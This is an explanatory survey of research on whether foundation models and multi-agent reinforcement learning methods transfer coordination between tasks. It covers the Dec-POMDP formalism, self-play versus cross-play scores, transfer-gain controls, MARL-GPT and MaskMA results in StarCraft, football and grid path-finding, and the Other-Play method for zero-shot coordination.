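# Can foundation models transfer coordination between multi-agent tasks?

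## What it means to transfer coordination, and how it is tested

A foundation model is a large model that its developers train once on broad data and then reuse, with or without further training, on many tasks. Language models are the best-known example. They learn to predict text, and this also helps them with translation, programming and many other tasks. In most of these tasks one model works alone, but many jobs people want to automate involve several agents, such as robots sharing a warehouse, characters on the same side in a game, or programs working on one project. These agents have to coordinate, which means choosing actions that depend on what the others do, so that the team gets a result its members could not get by acting independently.

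Nobody yet knows how far a foundation model can transfer coordination from the tasks it learned on (the source tasks) to a different one (the target task). Knowledge about the physical world tends to transfer. For example, a robot that can grip one table leg has learned much of what it needs to grip another. Knowledge about teammates transfers less reliably. Two robots that trained together may have adopted a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if everyone follows it, such as the robot on the left always going through a door first. A robot that trained separately will not know this convention.

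### A cooperative task written as a tuple

Much of the research uses multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which uses rewards to train several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns the agent's observations into an action. Agents rarely see the whole environment. For example, a robot at one end of a table sees its own end and perhaps part of its partner, so it has to choose actions based on what it has seen and done so far.

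The standard formal description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, write it as a tuple of eight parts, (n, S, A, T, 𝕆, O, R, γ):

- n is the number of agents.
- S is the set of states, each a full description of the situation: where the table is, where the robots are, where the walls stand.
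- A is the set of actions open to each agent.
- T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all agents together.
- 𝕆 is the set of joint observations, and O is the function that determines what each agent gets to see.
- R is the reward, a single number for the whole team, which also depends on the state and on everybody's actions.
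- γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy πᵢ maps agent i's history of observations and actions to a probability for each action in A. The aim is to find n policies that together maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

Coordination matters because T and R depend on the joint action. If the table rises only when both robots lift, neither robot gains anything by lifting alone. O makes coordination harder when, for example, the front robot can see a step in the doorway and the rear robot cannot. Ellis and colleagues reserve the term "meaningful partial observability" for cases like this, where one agent sees something that another needs, does not know and cannot work out from its own view. An overhead camera that showed the rear robot the step would remove the problem. If neither robot could detect the step, better teamwork would not solve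 the problem.

### What can differ between two tasks

One example of a change between tasks is adding a third robot to a team of two identical robots that carry a table across a flat room. The new robot is small and cannot lift its share of the weight, but it has a camera on a mast. The table below shows which parts of the tuple each type of change affects.

| What changes | Parts of the tuple affected | In the example |
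|---|---|---|
| Team size | n, and with it the joint actions, joint observations and T | A third robot joins |
| Roles (the part of the job each agent takes on) | Sometimes none; A or R if the task itself assigns the roles | One robot scouts ahead while two carry |
| Communication | A for the sender, 𝕆 and O for the receiver | A radio lets the scout report the step |
| Capabilities (what an agent is able to do) | A, T and O, separately for each agent | The small robot cannot lift but sees further |
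| Environment | S and T, sometimes R | Stairs replace the flat floor |
| Partners | None | A robot with the same body but different habits takes over one end |

A single set A assumes that all agents have the same actions, as in a homogeneous team, whose members are of the same type. In a heterogeneous team, whose members differ in capabilities, each agent i needs its own set Aᵢ. Team size is also a practical difficulty. If a neural network built for two robots has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, it cannot accept a third robot's position.

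A change of partner leaves the tuple unchanged. The tuple specifies what agents may do and what reward the team receives, but not how a teammate will behave, which may matter most to any one agent. From that agent's point of view, a new partner amounts to a new T, because the partner's choices affect what happens next. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to train agents to work with a model of human play. It treats the human model's choices as part of the environment's dynamics and then applies ordinary single-agent training.

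When a third robot joins two that have learned to carry a table together, some of what they learned should still apply, such as lifting at the same moment and slowing down when another robot does. A rule like "the left one goes first" has no clear meaning for three. An experiment that goes straight from two equal robots to three unequal ones can't show which behaviors transferred, because team size, capabilities and roles all change at once, and any of these changes could be why the robots drop the table. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this problem, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) call for tests that change one assumption while keeping the rest as stable as possible. Here, that would mean testing three identical robots and two unequal ones separately before testing three unequal ones.

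### Three recurring test environments

Most of the experiments take place in games, and three of them come up again and again.

In SMACv2, the benchmark by Ellis and colleagues, a team of agents fights battles in the video game StarCraft II against units run by the game's built-in AI. Each agent controls one army unit with a limited field of view. Unit types and starting positions are chosen at random in every episode, and the battles range from 5 units a side to 20 against 23.

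In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it for a shared reward. In some layouts the main difficulty is avoiding collisions, while in another neither cook can serve a dish without the other's help.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. They may share information only through a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand.

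The games test different parts of the tuple. Overcooked agents usually see the whole kitchen but don't know their partner's next move. Hanabi is built around hidden information, and there are too few hints to reveal it all. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that good players therefore read a second meaning, called a convention, into the choice of hint. For example, if a teammate points out a card, it is probably safe to play.

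### Two kinds of foundation model

One kind of foundation model is trained from scratch on recordings of several agents acting together. *MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a single network on expert play from three environments. The simplest way to train such a model is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the expert's action at each moment. The training data consists entirely of joint play, and the developers can list the tasks it covers.

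The other kind is the general-purpose language model, or the vision-language model, which also takes images. It is trained mostly on text and images made by people. In a coordination test, it typically receives the rules and the current situation as text and outputs an action. It may have learned a great deal about kitchens, doors and teamwork without having practised with a partner in the test environment. Outsiders usually cannot tell what its training data included.

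The difference affects what a good result means. If a model trained on recordings of joint play does well on a new task, something in those recordings was reusable. A language model may instead do well because of general reasoning, close reading of the rules, or a partly memorized strategy guide.

Tests also differ in how much adaptation they allow. Zero-shot transfer is performance on the target task with no training on that task. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset or on the new task. Between the two, Hu, Hady and colleagues place context conditioning, in which the model receives information about the task or the partner while it runs, but its weights stay fixed. Prompting is a form of context conditioning. Many language model tests called "zero-shot" supply a page of rules in the prompt that a network trained on recordings never gets, so the two kinds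 of score are hard to compare. Full retraining on the target task allows the most adaptation. It is a useful reference but, as the survey points out, it is not evidence that the original policy could adapt.

### Self-play and cross-play

When the partner changes, researchers compare two scores. Self-play is the score agents get with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. Cross-play is their score with agents that trained separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots learning to swerve out of each other's way. Each training run settles at random on left or right. Either choice works perfectly within a run, but robots from different runs crash half the time. The odds get worse with more options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players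 earn one point if they pull the same lever out of ten identical ones, so players who trained separately can expect 0.1 points.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, on a larger scale. Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with one self-play method, varying the network's design and the random seed (the number that sets the chance events in training). They then had each pairing, including each agent with itself, play 10,000 games. The mean score was 23.97 out of 25 when agents played with themselves but 2.52 when they played with each other, a failure that testing only self-play would have missed.

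Cross-play scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on which agents are in the pool. Another self-play agent in the same study, chosen for its good cross-play record, scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random seed. Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of one algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly identical strategies. Such agents could do well together but play poorly with unfamiliar partners. Scoring rules also vary. Bard and colleagues give a team zero if it loses all its lives, whereas Hu, Lerer and colleagues, in their games with human players, let the team keep the points it had earned. Teams with unfamiliar partners often run out of lives, so the choice of rule can change the average substantially.

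A low score with a new partner may also result from the partner playing badly. To check for this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the human model that served as the test partner. Its score showed roughly what was achievable with that partner. Agents trained through self-play scored far below that, so the partner's weakness could not explain the whole drop.

### Transfer gain

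For a change in the task itself, the basic measure is transfer gain: the score on the target task after pre-training, minus the score of the same model trained from scratch with the same target data. If J is the average score on the target task and D is the target data,

transfer gain(D) = J(pre-trained on source tasks, then trained on D) − J(same network from a random start, trained on D).

Suppose the pre-trained robots deliver 70 tables out of 100 after a thousand practice runs, and identical robots without pre-training deliver 55 after the same practice. The gain from pre-training is 15 tables. The 70 alone would not measure transfer, since most of it came from the practice.

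The gain from pre-training depends on how much target data there is. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes several older measures that use different points on the learning curve. Jumpstart is the gain before any target training, and asymptotic performance compares the two learners once both have stopped improving. Time to threshold measures how much sooner the pre-trained learner reaches a given score. A method can do better on one of these measures without doing better on another. Akula, Perepu and colleagues (2026) report that *ASALT*, their method for transferring policies between teams with different observations, learns faster than rival transfer methods but reaches about the same final win rates in scenarios where the observations match.

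In a zero-shot test, D is empty, so the formula's comparison model is a network with random weights, which nearly any pre-trained model will beat. A more informative baseline is a model of the same size with the same amount of pre-training on solo play.

The gain can also be negative. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on long sequences of Overcooked kitchens and compared their learning in each new kitchen with that of an agent starting afresh. It took the difference between their average scores over the whole learning period and divided it by the room left for improvement. Continuing to train the same network from kitchen to kitchen gave −0.32 on the easiest layouts and −0.59 on the hardest, so past experience slowed the agents' learning even though the game and recipe were the same.

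Tests of transfer also differ in whether they count the computation used for source training. Narvekar and colleagues call the result weak transfer if it is left out and strong transfer if it is included. The amount can be large. Bard and colleagues trained one group of Hanabi agents for 20 billion steps, which took an estimated 100 years of processor time. Leaving this out is fair for a foundation model that will serve dozens of tasks, but harder to defend for a method that trains on one source task to help with one target.

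### The controls a transfer claim needs

The subtraction works only if the comparison model has the same architecture and target data, is tuned as carefully, and lacks only the source data. Architecture matters because some networks process a team as a set with any number of members. Such a network may handle a fourth robot because of its design, regardless of its pre-training. Comparing it with an older network built for a fixed team size would then appear to show transfer where there was none.

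A transfer claim also needs a measure of single-agent skill. Carroll and colleagues suspect that mixed teams of humans and AI did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag because the AI players were individually strong. In Overcooked, Tomilin and colleagues divide the number of soups by what one perfect cook could deliver alone, so that a score above 1 means the pair beat the best soloist. I would be wrong to read every such score as coordination, however

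Two cooks who ignore each other in a roomy kitchen could deliver nearly twice as much as one, so outscoring a single cook doesn't show that a pair is coordinating. A stricter test compares the pair with two policies that each trained alone and were then placed in the same kitchen. The hardest layouts in *MEAL* also help, because their walls often split the kitchen so that no cook can finish a soup alone.

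For language models, the same control means testing solo ability separately. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 open-weight models on both solo ability and coordination. Among Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics, coding and science questions rose from 0.23 in the first generation to 0.64 in the third. On questions drawn from four coordination games, models of that size stayed between 0.2 and 0.35 up to generation 2.5. Solo skill can therefore rise without an equal rise in coordination, although the two abilities did correlate across the 41 models. The test used written questions about games instead of actual play, and the models date from 2023 to 2025, so the figures are no guide to the best current systems.

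A team can win a game without its agents responding to one another. Ellis and colleagues trained policies for SMAC, the predecessor of SMACv2, that received only the agent's identity and the time step. On some maps these blind policies won as often as policies with full observations, and they failed outright on only four maps. The agents were replaying a fixed sequence of moves. SMACv2 prevents this by randomizing teams and positions, and the blind policy learned nothing useful on any of its maps.

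Finally, the target task must not have been in the training data. For a model trained on recordings, researchers can check the list of recorded tasks. But an unseen task may still closely resemble the recorded ones. SMACv2, for example, draws its training and test battles from the same distribution, so a claim about new tasks needs a team size, unit type or map that the recordings left out. For language models, there is often no list to check. Hanabi players have put detailed guides to their conventions online, and a model may well have been trained on them. One remedy is to vary the task itself. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) changes, in every episode, which jobs need joint action and how many agents must take part, so that a remembered solution is of little use.

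## One model trained on several multi-agent environments

Researchers who train models from scratch on recorded play hope to repeat what worked for language by training one network on many kinds of teamwork, so that it learns something about teamwork in general. The most direct attempt so far is MARL-GPT, which Nesterova and colleagues trained on three quite different environments. It plays well in most of them, but it is much less clear whether training on any one environment helped it with the others.

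### Earlier models

The first obstacle was that networks were built for a fixed team size. UPDeT (Hu et al., 2021) avoids this by using a transformer, which accepts a list of any length. Each unit that an agent can see becomes one item on the list. The output for attacking an enemy comes from that enemy's item, so the set of possible attacks changes with the number of enemies. The same weights can therefore be used in StarCraft battles of different sizes.

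Unlike UPDeT, which learned by playing, the multi-agent decision transformer (MADT) learned from recorded games. Meng, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Pre-trained Multi-agent Decision Transformer*, pre-trained it on StarCraft games of varying quality and tested it on further battles with few or no examples. A decision transformer treats a game as a sequence and predicts the next action from the events so far and a target for the remaining reward. MADT splits a team's recording into one sequence per agent, so each agent learns only from its own observations. Meng, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *M3*, reported good results from pre-training on several StarCraft tasks at once.

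Google DeepMind's Gato (2022) showed that one transformer could play video games, control a robot arm and caption images, but its tasks were single-agent. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) later trained one policy on about 3,000 environments, compared with Gato's 596 tasks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MaskMA*, stayed inside StarCraft but set a more demanding test. They trained one network on expert recordings from 11 maps and tried it on 60 others, which combined the same nine unit types in new numbers. MADT, they point out, copes with battles of different sizes by keeping one long list of actions and switching off those that don't apply. The same place on the list can then stand for different things in different battles. MaskMA scores an attack from the features of the target. If hᵢ is the network's internal description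 of the attacking unit and hⱼ its description of the target, a small layer FC computes

score(i attacks j) = FC(hᵢ ⊕ hⱼ),

where ⊕ puts the two descriptions end to end. The enemy's number plays no part. The other new idea in MaskMA is to hide a random share of the units from each other during training, which prepares the agents for the narrow view they have in play.

MaskMA won 77.8% of battles on the 60 new maps, and MADT, trained on the same recordings, won 43.7%. On the training maps, with each agent limited to its own view, a plain transformer won 8%. Adding either of MaskMA's two ideas alone raised this to about 40%, and adding both raised it to 89%.

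But the scores vary widely from map to map. Both models won every battle of five marines against four, so some of the new maps were easy. On a training map with three stalkers and five zealots a side, MaskMA won 99% of its battles. On an unseen map with the same types of unit but fewer of them, two stalkers and three zealots a side, it won 9%.

Liu and colleagues also changed the team on a training map where eight marines face nine. With MaskMA controlling all eight, the team won 87% of battles. When a weaker policy, which wins 41% by itself, controlled half the marines and MaskMA the rest, the team won 80%. If one marine froze a fifth of the way into the battle, the team won only 2%. Seven marines against nine never won, but they won 80% if an eighth joined them a fifth of the way in. The eighth marine turned the battle into one that MaskMA had trained on, so this last result may not show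 quick adaptation to a new teammate.

### Three environments and their experts

MARL-GPT covers two environments besides the StarCraft benchmark SMACv2. Google Research Football is a simulated football game with short drills and full 11-a-side matches. In POGEMA, robots on a grid have to reach their goals without blocking each other, and a robot that reaches its goal immediately gets a new one.

Nesterova and colleagues first needed experts to imitate. For StarCraft and football, they trained their own with independent PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which each agent learns from its own experience. This took 20 billion steps for each difficulty level of the full football match. For POGEMA, they used RHCR, a planner that uses the whole map to plan all the robots' moves together, a short stretch at a time. During play, the robots have only local observations, so a network controlling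 them can't be expected to match the planner's score.

They then recorded the experts playing, collecting roughly 400 million samples from SMACv2, 100 million from football and a billion from POGEMA. Each sample contains one agent's observation, the expert's action, the available actions and the reward. Every training batch draws equally on the three environments so that the POGEMA samples don't dominate.

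### Encoding an enemy's health

A StarCraft agent observes positions and health values, while a POGEMA robot observes nearby obstacles and other robots. MARL-GPT fits both kinds of observation into one network by turning every observed number into a separate token, a transformer's unit of input.

Take an enemy in a StarCraft battle with 62% of its health left, which the agent receives as the number 0.62. By itself, 0.62 could be anything: a coordinate, a distance, the agent's own health. MARL-GPT first passes it through a linear layer L, which turns one number into a vector of 256 numbers and is the same for every environment. It then adds four more vectors, known as embeddings, whose values it learns during training:

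- The attribute embedding identifies the property. In the StarCraft example that Nesterova and colleagues give, the x position is attribute 0, the y position is 1 and health is 2.
- The team embedding separates the agent itself (0), its allies (1) and its enemies (2).
- The agent embedding picks out one member of the team. The first enemy is number 0.
- The time embedding gives the age of the observation, with 0 for the present and 1 for the previous step.

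The token for this enemy's health is therefore

L(0.62) + attribute[2] + team[2] + agent[0] + time[0].

An ally's health would have the same attribute embedding but different team and agent embeddings. This lets the network apply what it learns about one unit's low health to other units. The scheme doesn't require a fixed number of units, and an observation can contain up to 700 numbers. For StarCraft and football, these numbers include the agent's recent observations, up to six steps in the main model, because an enemy that has just moved out of sight still matters.

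Someone has to assign the numbers by hand for each environment. Attribute 2 is health in StarCraft and could be something unrelated in football.

### From tokens to actions

The transformer combines the tokens into one internal description of the situation, which feeds two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each of 20 actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow each action. A mask sets the probability of every unavailable action to zero, so a StarCraft unit can't shoot at an enemy out of range.

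All three environments share the 20 outputs, but the meaning of an output depends on the environment. With the standard numbering of actions, output 9 would be an attack on the fourth enemy in StarCraft and a long pass in football. POGEMA wouldn't use it.

Training minimises the sum of four terms. For an observation o, the expert's action a, the reward r that followed and the next observation o′, they are

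L = CE(π(o), a) − 0.1 · A(o, a) · log π(a | o) + CE(Q(o, a), r + γQ̄(o′, a′)) + CE(Q(o, a⁻), q_min).

CE (cross-entropy) measures how far predicted probabilities are from the right answer. It works for the critic too, because the critic assigns a probability to each of 20 bins of possible values.

The first term is behaviour cloning, which trains the network to give the expert's action a high probability, such as attacking a weakened enemy. The second is the actor term, in which A is the advantage, the critic's estimate for the expert's action minus the critic's average estimate over the actions the policy would choose. This term makes above-average actions more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the network doesn't have to copy the expert's mistakes.

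The last two terms train the critic. The first compares its estimate with the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next step (γ is 0.95, and the bar on Q marks a frozen copy of the critic). The second pushes the estimates for actions that the policy rarely chooses, written a⁻, towards a minimum value. Without this second term, the critic could give a very high estimate to an action that no expert tried, because the recordings contain no data to correct it.

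The main model is small by current standards, with 7 million parameters. Training it took 161 hours on eight H100 processors.

### Results on the training tasks

Nesterova and colleagues compared MARL-GPT with five standard methods for learning from recordings. They trained each method on all the tasks of one environment, and the table below shows the best of the five scores on each task. The expert column shows the score of the policy or planner that made the recordings.

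| Task | Best single-environment baseline | MARL-GPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Terran 5 against 5 | 88% | 93% | 91% |
| StarCraft, Terran 5 against 6 | 51% | 63% | 61% |
| StarCraft, Protoss 5 against 6 | 30% | 54% | 49% |
| StarCraft, Zerg 5 against 6 | 38% | 46% | 48% |
| Football, corner kick | 60% | 43% | 40% |
| Football, full match, easy opponent | 43% | 98% | 99% |
| Football, full match, hard opponent | 40% | 68% | 94% |
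| POGEMA, random maps (goals per step) | 0.26 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| POGEMA, mazes (goals per step) | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.55 |

(Terran, Protoss and Zerg are StarCraft's three races, each with its own unit types. An appendix table in the same work has other football scores for MARL-GPT, including 83% for the corner kick; the ones above come from the main results.)

In StarCraft, a single network matches experts trained only on that game. It falls well short against the hard football opponent, and in POGEMA it reaches 54 to 62% of the planner's score.

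Some of the shortfall in POGEMA comes from the reward. A version that used only behaviour cloning did better there, with 1.46 goals per step on random maps. The reward was one point for each move towards the goal, so a robot earned nothing for stepping aside to let another through, even though the planner makes such moves to clear jams. Nesterova and colleagues say that a good reward for path-finding is hard to design because it would have to capture coordination and conflict resolution.

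They also found that robots in POGEMA do best when they choose moves at random according to the network's probabilities, while in StarCraft and football, always taking the most probable action worked better. Robots that share one network and face similar situations tend to make the same choice, and they block each other if they keep stepping the same way. The network often gives several moves nearly equal probabilities, so some randomness helps the robots choose different moves, though less reliably than a convention about who goes first would.

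### Larger teams

For the StarCraft transfer tests, Nesterova and colleagues used versions of the model with much shorter training. An asterisk in the table marks battles of a type that was not in that version's training data.

| Battle | Trained on teams of 5 | Same, without the cloning term | Trained without Terran | Fine-tuned on teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran 5 against 5 | 88% | 80% | 44%* | 92% |
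| Terran 5 against 6 | 52% | 41% | 16%* | 62% |
| Terran 7 against 7 | 16%* | 60%* | 2%* | 88%* |
| Terran 10 against 10 | 0%* | 47%* | 0%* | 88% |
| Protoss 10 against 10 | 0%* | 8%* | 0%* | 81% |
| Zerg 10 against 10 | 1%* | 28%* | 0%* | 43% |

A model that wins 88% of Terran battles with five units a side wins none with ten, even though its encoding accepts the larger team. A network's ability to take a bigger team as input is therefore little evidence that it can win with one.

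Removing the cloning term raised the win rate in the ten-a-side Terran battles from 0 to 47%, but the model did worse in the battles it had trained on. One possible reason is that cloning ties the network to the exact actions in the recordings, and the recorded experts never faced more than six enemies.

After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 9 million samples from ten-unit battles, the pre-trained model won 88% of the Terran ones. For comparison, Nesterova and colleagues trained a new network on all the five-unit tasks plus the ten-a-side Terran task. It reached 71% after 3,000 steps and 83% after 10,000. The pre-trained model learned faster, but the comparison doesn't quite isolate the gain from transfer, because no new network was trained on the same 9 million samples.

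The new network produced a more interesting result by accident. It was trained on Protoss teams of five and Terran teams of ten, but it won about 60% of battles with Protoss teams of ten, which it had not been trained on. It also won at least 80% of seven-a-side Terran battles, which were new to it too. So one large task in the recordings was enough for the network to combine a familiar race with a familiar team size. I think this is the best evidence of transfer in these experiments, but it comes entirely from within StarCraft.

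### New races, drills and maps

Without any Terran training data, the model won 44% of five-a-side Terran battles. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its win rate from about 40% to 80%. The original critic had learned to give low values to any action the experts didn't take, which discourages exploration, so the researchers froze the actor and trained a new critic before updating the policy.

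When fine-tuned on three football drills it hadn't seen, such as scoring into an empty goal, the model learned them faster than an expert that started from scratch. But the expert was a smaller network, so the difference could come from the architecture as well as the pre-training.

Nesterova and colleagues tested which StarCraft tasks prepare a network for which others. They trained six small decision transformers, each on 2% of the recordings from one task, and tested each network on all six tasks. Networks transferred well between Terran and Zerg. The one trained on five-a-side Terran battles won 44% of the Zerg battles of that size, and the one trained on five-a-side Zerg battles won 47% of the Terran ones. Networks trained on either race won at most 3.4% of Protoss battles, and the Protoss networks did no better on Terran or Zerg battles.

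Nesterova and colleagues offer a tactical explanation: Terran and Zerg units both fight by surrounding the enemy or by retreating while they shoot, whereas Protoss play depends on managing energy shields. This is plausible, but the input might also matter. Only Protoss units have shields, so their observations contain values that the other races lack. In a network without the attribute embeddings, these extra values could shift all the later ones into unfamiliar positions.

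Training on harder battles also helped. Networks trained with five units against six did about as well in even battles as networks trained on even battles, and they won between one and a half and nearly three times as often when outnumbered.

Transfer to new maps was the easiest. MARL-GPT trained on POGEMA's random maps and mazes, then played on two unseen sets of maps, one laid out like warehouses and the other like city streets. It scored 1.02 goals per step on the warehouse maps and 2.72 on the street maps, which is 43% and 78% of the planner's scores of 2.35 and 3.48. This is about the same range as on familiar maps. Only the layout of the walls changes here, while the observations, the actions and the behaviour of the other robots stay the same. Nesterova and colleagues also ran the unchanged policy on three small wheeled robots in a physical copy of one maze, using ordinary navigation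 software to drive them.

### Why transfer fails

Nesterova and colleagues watched recordings of the failed StarCraft battles and found two recurring problems.

In the larger battles, the agents often didn't attack the last few enemies. StarCraft numbers the enemies, and attacking each one is a separate action. The model had faced at most six enemies in the five-unit tasks, so it had never needed to choose "attack enemy 7". A team that attacks only the first six of ten enemies can't win. This accounts for the drop to zero, and it fits the smaller drop at seven a side, where only one enemy has an unfamiliar number.

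The failure has little to do with teamwork. The model may well have learned to gather several units on one target, but it had no trained output for attacking target number seven. MaskMA avoids this problem by scoring each attack from the target's features, and its win rate was still 79% on unseen maps with more than 20 units. Another remedy, used in *DLM* (Zhang, Cheng and He, 2026), is to write observations and actions as text.

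The second problem was that some units had no counterpart in the training data. The model trained only on Zerg and Protoss lost mainly in Terran battles with healing units. Neither Zerg nor Protoss has a healer in these tasks, so no recording contained anything like the required behaviour. Solving this problem requires examples of healing or some knowledge from elsewhere of what a healer is for, rather than a better numbering scheme.

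Both problems get worse when the environments are entirely different. The hand-made numbering doesn't show the network that a position in StarCraft and a position in football are the same kind of thing, and the same output can mean an attack in one and a pass in the other. Nesterova and colleagues' long-term goal is a model that carries cooperative behaviour across diverse environments, but they write that at present this "remains out of reach".

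### Did the environments help each other?

The abstract of MARL-GPT nevertheless presents the model as a step towards a multi-agent equivalent of ChatGPT. For that comparison to hold, training on football ought to make the model better at StarCraft, or at least quicker to learn it, because storing three separate skills in one network isn't enough.

MARL-GPT was trained on three environments, and it outperformed single-environment models on nearly every task. The extra environments could explain the gap, but so could other differences. The single-environment models received their observations as raw vectors, without MARL-GPT's embeddings for attribute, team, agent and time. They also had different architectures, and most had different training objectives.

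In one experiment on models with short training, removing the embeddings cut the win rate for Terran at five against six from 53 to 41%, and the score in POGEMA's mazes from 0.75 to 0.56 goals per step. Results in the two football drills tested hardly changed. The embeddings explain only part of the advantage, since the maze score without them is still four times the best rival's. The rest could come from the other environments, the way the network treats each observed number as a separate token, or the critic.

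What's missing is a simple control: the same network, with the same embeddings and the same four-part loss, trained on one environment. The nearest thing to it is the path-finding specialist that Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues describe in *MAPF-GPT* (2025). It is also a transformer, and it learned only by imitating expert solutions to path-finding problems. The fair comparison is with the cloning-only version of MARL-GPT:

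| POGEMA maps | Cloning-only MARL-GPT | MAPF-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| Mazes | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Warehouses | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| City streets | 2.71 | 2.99 |

The specialist is slightly ahead on three of the four. Only the results on the warehouse maps suggest a benefit from broader training, and I consider them weak evidence because the two models also differ in their encoding.

The StarCraft results allow another rough comparison. The version of MARL-GPT trained on Zerg and Protoss recordings, but no Terran data, won 44% of five-a-side Terran battles. A small decision transformer trained on 2% of the recordings from a single Zerg task won 47%. The architectures differ, so this doesn't prove much either. Still, if broad training had taught the larger model something general about fighting as a team, it would probably have done better on a new race.

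Sharing a network can also hurt performance. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports the kind of control that MARL-GPT lacks, although only for single agents. It compares one network trained on 26 Atari games with separate networks of the same size, each trained on one game. The networks learn to predict what happens next in a game. At a fixed size, the shared network predicted less well because it had to divide its capacity among 26 unrelated games. But the variety protected it from overfitting, so it could be made larger with less risk. MARL-GPT may also be limited by its capacity. When Nesterova and colleagues shrank it from 7 million parameters to 2 million, its score in the mazes fell by half.

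Training a bigger network on more environments doesn't by itself show whether coordination transfers. Kulak's model has 308 million parameters, and on about 1,000 of its 3,000 environments it matches a policy that specialised in that environment. Nearly all of the evaluation used environments from the training set. Kulak calls it "an important open question" whether the model has learned strategies that transfer or mostly separate habits for each environment. Starting from the weights of a language model made no measurable difference in early trials.

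Other recent multi-agent work does test transfer, but between more similar tasks. *ASALT* includes transfer from football drills to full matches, as well as tests in StarCraft and a simple particle world. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a memory of earlier play to consult, and reports faster adaptation to unseen tasks in StarCraft and a foraging game.

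The decisive experiment for MARL-GPT would be to pre-train the network on only football and POGEMA, fine-tune it on a limited number of StarCraft recordings, and measure the transfer gain. A positive gain would show that something transferred, and comparison with a baseline pre-trained on solo play would show whether it was coordination or just general skill at moving towards targets and around obstacles. Nesterova and colleagues have promised to release the code, recordings and weights, and the network has only 7 million parameters, so a university lab could easily run this experiment.

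## New partners, new team sizes and learned conventions

In MARL-GPT's tests, one network controlled every team member, so no agent had to work with an unfamiliar partner. Most methods for handling unfamiliar partners try to keep agents from learning arbitrary habits. A few instead let an agent learn its partner's habits during play.

### Why self-play produces private conventions

Self-play searches for a pair of policies, π¹ and π², with the highest joint score, J(π¹, π²). In many cooperative games, several pairs tie for the best score, as with the robots that can swerve left or right. Once a training run has settled on one side, neither robot can improve the score by switching alone, because the two would crash.

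Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play works differently in competitive and cooperative games. A chess program that finds a winning trick soon faces a copy of itself that has learned to counter it, so self-play keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, self-play stops producing new situations once the partners have agreed on a way to play.

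Hu and colleagues use a second version of the lever game to show what self-play misses. Both players still score 1 point if they pull the same lever out of the first nine, but they score only 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. They can't talk, and they play once.

A pair that trains together can score more with a 1-point lever than with the odd one, so every training run settles on one of the nine. Two agents from separate runs have a one in nine chance of having settled on the same lever, so they average about 0.11 points. If both pulled the odd lever, they would get 0.9 every time, about eight times as much.

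The nine equal levers have no labels that both players share, so one player's third lever may be the other's seventh. Only the odd lever can be described in a way both would understand. A player who works this out, and expects the partner to do the same, will pull it. The player needs that expectation because pulling the odd lever earns no reward when the partner is a self-play agent.

People often solve such problems with shared background knowledge. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same famous landmark. Hu and colleagues deliberately study agents without such knowledge, an assumption that reasonably fits networks trained from scratch but not language models.

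### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues turned the reasoning behind the odd lever into a training method, Other-Play, which uses the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ is a way of relabelling states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged. For the transition function T, this means that

T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a),

and the same has to hold for the rewards and the observations. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the odd lever isn't, because it changes the payoffs.

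Where self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

the average score over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In effect, each agent trains with a partner whose labels someone has shuffled. Suppose both agents favour the same 1-point lever. Shuffling turns the partner's choice into any of the nine with equal probability, so the average score drops to 1/9. No shuffle moves the odd lever, so it still earns 0.9, and training now favours it.

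In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random reordering, so a card that looks red to one may look blue to the other. A convention such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then fails, and the agents drop it. Conventions about ranks can survive because the ranks are not reordered.

Hu and colleagues prove that if everyone trains with Other-Play, nobody can expect a higher score by switching to a different method. Designers who have never met still have to agree beforehand on a training method and a list of symmetries, but that is easier than agreeing on a convention for every game.

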